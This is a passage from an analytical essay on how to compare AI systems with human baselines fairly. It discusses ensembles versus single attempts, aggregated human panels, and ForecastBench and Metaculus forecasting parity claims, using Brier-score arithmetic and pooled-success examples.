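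Cost is better treated as a separate claim from parity. Agent S matched the human score on OSWorld under the point-score rule, but it probably cost more than paying a person to do the same tasks. An employer needs to know both facts, while someone who wants to know whether AI can do a task at all needs only the score.

The most reasonable policy is to count any system that gives one answer per task, as long as the claim names the ensemble and not one of its members. The developer should also publish the single-attempt score, the number of attempts and the cost. Simular's announcement explained that Agent S selects the best of several agents' work but left out the single-attempt scores of 62.6% and 66.0%, so readers couldn't tell that most of the individual attempts came from systems well below the human baseline.

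### How leaderboards label multiple attempts

SQuAD's leaderboard labels most systems "ensemble" or "single model". The labels make it easy to find the best result of each kind, but they don't show how many models an ensemble contains. For example, BERT's ensemble had seven models and Alibaba's had 15.

On the OSWorld leaderboard, Xie and colleagues distinguish general models, models trained specifically to use computers, and agentic frameworks, which organize one or more models into a workflow. Another column, "Multi-rollout", shows whether the system made several complete attempts at each task. Of the 15 entries above the human baseline, only Agent S has a "Yes" in this column.

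The "Runs" column shows how many times somebody ran the whole evaluation, not how many attempts the system made at each task. Agent S's 72.6% therefore counts as one run, even though the system attempted every task ten times.

Even these labels miss some kinds of selection. GTA1, another agent on the list, generates several possible actions at each step and has a judge choose one. The leaderboard lists "No" under "Multi-rollout", which is correct because GTA1 completes each task only once. But it still uses computation to generate many actions that it never takes, so comparing the resources agents use requires knowing the total amount of computation as well as the number of finished attempts.

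## What if the human baseline is itself a group of people?

When several people contribute to a human baseline, its meaning depends on how researchers combine their results. An average of their scores describes one typical person. A majority vote, like those behind some of SuperGLUE's baselines, describes a group that gives one answer. Counting a task as solved if anyone in the group solved it describes what the group could achieve if somebody always knew whose answer was right.

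### Four ways to pair people and systems

The AI side can also be one system or several, so there are four possible pairings. The table gives an example of each.

| Pairing | Example | If the AI side scores higher | If the AI side scores lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system, one person | GPT-5.4 and students on OSWorld | The system is better than a typical person | The system is worse than a typical person |
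| One system, several people | DeBERTa and panels of five on BoolQ | The system is better than the group, and probably than a typical member | The system may still be better than every member |
| Several systems, one person | Alibaba's 15 models and single workers on SQuAD | The ensemble is better than a typical person, but its members may not be | The ensemble is worse, and its members probably are too |
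| Several systems, several people | Ten bots and ten professional forecasters on Metaculus | The AI group is better than the human group | The AI group is worse than the human group |

These conclusions hold only if the difference is too large to be due to chance. When one side has more members than the other, the result is most informative if the smaller side wins. A single model that loses to a panel may still be better than every person on it, because the panel benefits from combining its members' answers. A single model that beats a panel has done so without that advantage.

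### Why an average forecast beats a typical forecaster

Forecasting clearly shows the advantage of a group because the answers are probabilities, which can be averaged. The Brier score of a forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

Suppose that one person forecasts 60% and another 90%, so their average forecast is 75%.

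| Outcome | Error of 60% forecast | Error of 90% forecast | Mean of the two errors | Error of the 75% average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.085 | 0.0625 |
| The event doesn't happen | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.585 | 0.5625 |

The average forecast beats the mean error by 0.0225 in both cases. That number is the variance of the two forecasts, since each is 0.15 away from their average. The same relationship holds for any number of forecasts:

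error of the average forecast = mean error of the forecasts − variance of the forecasts

Averaging therefore helps more when forecasters disagree more, and not at all when they all give the same number. The average doesn't always beat the best forecaster. If the event happens, the person who said 90% does much better.

Many forecasting projects use the median instead, which limits the influence of extreme forecasts but lacks this guarantee. If three people forecast 10%, 20% and 90% and the event happens, the median forecast has a squared error of 0.64, which is worse than the average of their individual squared errors, 0.49.

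### ForecastBench and the superforecaster median

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests how well AI systems predict events that haven't happened yet, so no system can have seen the answers in training. It uses two kinds of question. Dataset questions, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%, come from templates and regularly updated statistics. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where people have already estimated the probability.

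The researchers asked members of the public and superforecasters, people with consistently strong records in forecasting tournaments, to answer 200 questions. Each group's median forecast on each question served as a human baseline. In 2024, leading models did about as well as the public's median and significantly worse than the superforecasters'. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, reports that 39 superforecasters took part and made their forecasts only once, in July 2024.

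In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, published new results. A reader commented that it seemed unfair to compare a single model with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member. The reader suggested comparing one model with one superforecaster, or a crowd of models with a crowd of superforecasters.

The more the superforecasters disagreed, the more unfair the comparison is. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the superforecasters led the best AI entries by 0.017 Brier points in January 2026. If their forecasts on a typical question had a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, averaging them would improve on a typical member's score by 0.13², or about 0.017, which is the whole lead. With a standard deviation of five points, the improvement would be 0.0025.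 A median would probably give a similar gain. The benchmark publishes individual human forecasts, so researchers could check how a typical superforecaster compares with the AI entries.

The objection is weaker for the top AI entries, because they also combined forecasts. xAI averaged eight forecasts from its Grok model for each question. A company called Cassi collected forecasts from two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5, and had another model analyse the reasoning and make the final forecast.

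Multiple forecasts from an AI system also form a group, but probably not a very varied one. If Grok's eight forecasts had a standard deviation of three points, averaging them would improve the score by only 0.0009. Eight superforecasters who disagreed more would gain more from averaging.

### The July 2026 parity claim

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* named an updated version of Cassi's system the best AI entry. Cassi's system also became the first to rank above the superforecaster median on market questions. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters as well.

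The evidence for parity was that tests failed to find a difference. If a system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would be quite common. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.15 and 0.16 for xAI's two entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. Too little data could produce the same result, as it could under Microsoft's definition of parity in translation.

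Dominus reports that, on market questions, Cassi's errors were 0.0220 lower than the market's and the superforecasters' were 0.0173 lower, which puts Cassi ahead by 0.0047. The 95% intervals in the analysis imply a standard error of about 0.009 for each margin over the market. Cassi and the superforecasters answered different questions, so the two margins should be roughly independent, and the 95% interval for Cassi's lead runs from about −0.020 to 0.029.

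That is a wide range. In January, Bastani and colleagues equated the overall gap of 0.017 points with about a year of AI progress. The market questions alone aren't enough to tell whether a system has caught up with the superforecasters or is still about a year behind.

Much of this uncertainty is in the human score, because only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had been resolved by August 2026. Running more AI systems on more questions won't make that score more precise.

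The evidence is stronger on dataset questions. The institute reported that 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on its preliminary leaderboard, which covers only those questions. One lucky entry can't explain that result, although a human score that was poor by chance could put all 17 ahead. The institute also points out that dataset questions may favor AI systems, which can look up a lot of data and calculate how often similar events have happened.

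### Is the human snapshot too old?

In *Not So Fast* (2026), Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, rejected the claim. It objected that AI systems keep improving while the human score comes from a single exercise in 2024. It also pointed out that the superforecasters worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, although they normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts. The company cited experimental evidence that teams are more accurate than individuals.

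The reader thought the median gave people an unfair advantage over a single model, while Good Judgment objects that it leaves out much of what makes a human group effective. Both are right about what the median includes, since it benefits from combining independent opinions but not from forecasters telling each other about mistakes or missing facts.

The age of the forecasts is only a limited problem, because the superforecasters' 2024 predictions and the newest systems' 2026 predictions are for different questions. The benchmark compares the two groups by adjusting each forecast's score for the difficulty of its question. On market questions, it subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due from the forecast's own squared error.

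The superforecasters' average error on their 57 resolved market questions was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, which gives an adjusted score of −0.0173. The next step is to check whether a newer system beats the market by more than 0.0173 on its own questions.

This comparison works only if the market is equally hard to beat on both sets of questions. Dominus found that forecasters tend to do better relative to the market when its price is close to 50%, so a different mix of questions could distort the comparison. But correcting for the mix changed the superforecasters' score by only 0.0006. If markets have become more accurate since 2024, which the correction can't show, the comparison makes newer systems look worse than they are.

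Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes a superforecaster who raised another concern in an earlier survey by the institute, expecting that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance." The leaderboard had 273 entries in August, so the top entry's score probably includes some luck, whereas the human group had only one chance to set its score.

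### Are the systems copying the market?

On market questions, forecasters see the market's price from ten days before the forecasts are due. Good Judgment notes that forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given, and argues that nobody had explored whether the leading systems make their own forecasts or mostly repackage market prices.

Dominus tried to answer this by calculating the score of a forecaster who submits the price unchanged. The table gives figures for August 11, 2026, on ForecastBench's index, where higher scores are better and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50.

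| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Someone who copies the price shown | 70.9 |
| Someone who copies the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Cassi's system scored almost six points higher than it would have by copying the price shown, so pure copying doesn't explain its result. It also did better than the more recent price it might have looked up on the due date. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price, and none was clearly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests.

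Without that correction, both Cassi and the superforecasters beat the market. Dominus considers it fair to test them separately because other people had already singled them out. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were always the benchmark's standard, but less convincing for Cassi, because the institute had singled it out for a high score that came from many of the same questions.

People could use the market price too, since it appeared with all 90 market questions in the human set. One superforecaster wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. So the price doesn't make the comparison unfair, but parity on these questions means only being as good as superforecasters at improving on a market price, which is different from forecasting an event that no market covers.

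Bastani and colleagues explain that when Cassi's forecast differed greatly from the market price, a model reviewed the forecast and could adjust it. This improved Cassi's score by nearly 0.01 Brier points. A company that wants forecasts about its own sales or suppliers would have no market price to use, so ForecastBench's results may not apply.

Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions. An AI system matched but didn't beat the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market data. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. The evidence is relevant, but it covers one narrow kind of question and comes from a company with an interest in the result.

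### The latest ForecastBench standing

In August, Cassi's system led the superforecasters 76.6 to 75.6 on market questions, after first passing them on June 29. The lead is far too small to rule out chance.

Scores from different dates are not comparable. In April, the superforecasters scored 80.3 on market questions and the best AI system scored 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). By August, the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts hadn't changed. Dominus attributes the fall to the index, which the benchmark recalculates as the pool of questions gets harder. Comparing April's AI score with August's human score would wrongly suggest that AI was already ahead in April.

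The institute announced a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. If people and systems answer the same questions, the comparison will no longer have to rely on different questions spread over two years. Good Judgment would also like forecasters to be able to update their predictions over time, which would bring the human baseline closer to how superforecasters usually work.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a November post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, said that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions, and gave ForecastBench as one example. ForecastBench supports only the weaker claim that the best systems are close to the superforecaster median. Its data don't establish that they beat the median, or even that they match it within a small margin.

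### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus, a forecasting site, avoids several of these problems by comparing two groups on the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.935).

On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. A lead of 0.26 points is tiny, equivalent to the professionals giving the correct outcome 70% when the bots gave it 69.8%.

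Metaculus took good steps to make the comparison fair. In the spring season, it chose the ten bots for the team by their results on questions the professionals didn't answer, so a bot couldn't get in through luck on the shared questions. The bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. The professionals had three days per question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts, so they were much more like a team than ForecastBench's superforecasters were.

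The result is a statistical tie, but the teams may not be closely matched. A lead of 0.26 points with a p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the true difference could be about six points in either direction. With a six-point difference, one team would assign the correct outcome a probability of 70% when the other assigned it about 66%.

It is much clearer that the gap has narrowed since 2025. The bots trailed Metaculus's professionals by 20.03 points in the second quarter of that year, then by 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer. Good Judgment wrote in July 2026 that the professionals had led in every competition "by a large margin", but that description did not fit the spring result.

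The two teams were almost level, but the individual results look better for people. Wilson reports that four of the ten professionals scored higher than every bot, and that professionals took six of the top ten places. However, rankings of many individuals are sensitive to luck, so the team comparison is more reliable.

Another contest that ranked individuals had the opposite result. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems finished first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. The results don't necessarily conflict, because Metaculus had chosen its ten professionals for their track records, whereas the Cup was open to anyone.

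*Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes recent tournament successes as more like exhibition results than strict head-to-head competitions. That seems right for the Cup, which shows that AI systems can win against a large field, but not that they would beat a team of selected professionals.

The Metaculus results also show that a bigger group isn't always better. A team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below the professionals, far worse than the team of ten. In the spring, the best bot alone was 4.51 points behind, and teams of two to ten bots were around two points behind. Adding a few good bots seemed to help, although those differences were small enough to be noise, while adding hundreds of weaker ones clearly lowered the score. Adding many inexperienced forecasters to a group of experts could weaken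 a human baseline in the same way.

In an earlier comparison between groups, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) combined the forecasts of 12 models and concluded in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* that the combined forecasts rivalled a human crowd's in accuracy. But the comparison covered only 31 questions, and Karger and colleagues point out that this limited its statistical power.

### When one success is enough

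Group baselines are highest when a task counts as solved if any member solved it. Suppose three people each solve 60% of a test's tasks and their successes are independent. The chance that all three fail on a task is 0.4³, or 6.4%, so together they solve 93.6%.

A majority vote among the same three people would be right only 64.8% of the time if the tasks were yes-or-no questions. The table shows how a system that scores 80% compares with each of these human baselines.

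| Human baseline from the same three people | Human score | Is a system with 80% ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 60% | yes |
| Majority vote | 64.8% | yes |
| Solved by at least one person | 93.6% | no |

As with ensembles, shared failures would lower the pooled score. If all three people solved the same tasks, it would be only 60%. To benefit from pooling, the group also needs someone who can recognize the right answer.

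Pooling explains why ARC-AGI-2 can appear to have two very different human scores. As Margondai and colleagues noted, 62% of human attempts succeeded, but essentially every puzzle was solved by at least some people. A system that scored 80% would be well above the 62% rate and well below the pooled score of nearly 100%. Its developer could correctly claim that it had beaten the average person, while a critic could correctly point out that people could solve puzzles the system couldn't.

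A pooled score depends on how many people tried each puzzle as well as how capable they were, so a score of nearly 100% is less impressive than it sounds. If every attempt had an independent 62% chance of success, five people would solve 99.2% of the puzzles between them. Real puzzles vary in difficulty, so reaching that score may take more people. If half the puzzles had a 94% success rate and the other half 30%, the average would still be 62%, but five people would solve only about 92% of them.

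A fair comparison for a pooled human score is a pooled AI score. If a system solved 70% of the tasks on each attempt and its attempts were independent, at least one of three attempts would solve 97.3% of the tasks, compared with 93.6% for the three people. A single attempt would score more than 20 points below the three people. In practice, the attempts would probably tend to fail on the same tasks, which would make the gain from pooling smaller.

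In Epoch AI's contest on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, people competed in teams. The average team's score is already a group baseline, because teammates can divide the work and check one another's answers. The share of problems solved by at least one team is a higher baseline that combines the results of several teams.

The average team's score can be far below the teams' pooled score, which counts every problem that at least one team solved. Suppose that eight teams in a contest each solve 20% of the problems, and that their pooled score is 40%. A system that solves 30% beats the average team but not the pooled score. If the teams' successes had been independent, they would have solved about 83% of the problems between them, so a pooled score of 40% means that they mostly solved the same problems.

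The average team is the better comparison for someone deciding whether to hire a team or use the system. The pooled score is more useful for finding out whether the system can solve anything that no team could. But which problems the system solved matters more than how many, because a system that solves 30% of the problems may solve some that all eight teams missed.

### What should a like-for-like comparison match?

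Eight people will usually make more varied mistakes than one model does in eight attempts, so giving both sides the same number of members isn't enough. That variety is a strength of human groups, so a comparison shouldn't try to remove it. But the developer should say whether an AI group consists of different systems or repeated attempts by one.

Evaluators should combine the AI systems' answers as closely as possible to the way they combine the human answers. If the human score is a median, the AI group's score should be a median or a similar combination of forecasts. If the human group gets credit when any member succeeds, the AI group should too. If the people can discuss their answers, the AI systems should also be able to exchange information, unless the purpose is to test how well the systems work separately.

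Even two well-matched comparisons can give different answers. Suppose a typical person scores 60%, a group of people 75%, one system 70% and a group of systems 73%. The single system is ten points ahead of a typical person, but the group of systems is two points behind the group of people. People gain 15 points from working as a group and systems gain only three, perhaps because the systems make similar mistakes.

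Publishing all four scores would let readers choose the comparison they need. An employer replacing one person's work could compare 70% with 60%. A government that already consults a panel of experts could compare its panel's 75% with the systems' 73%, and would have no reason yet to expect better answers from the systems.
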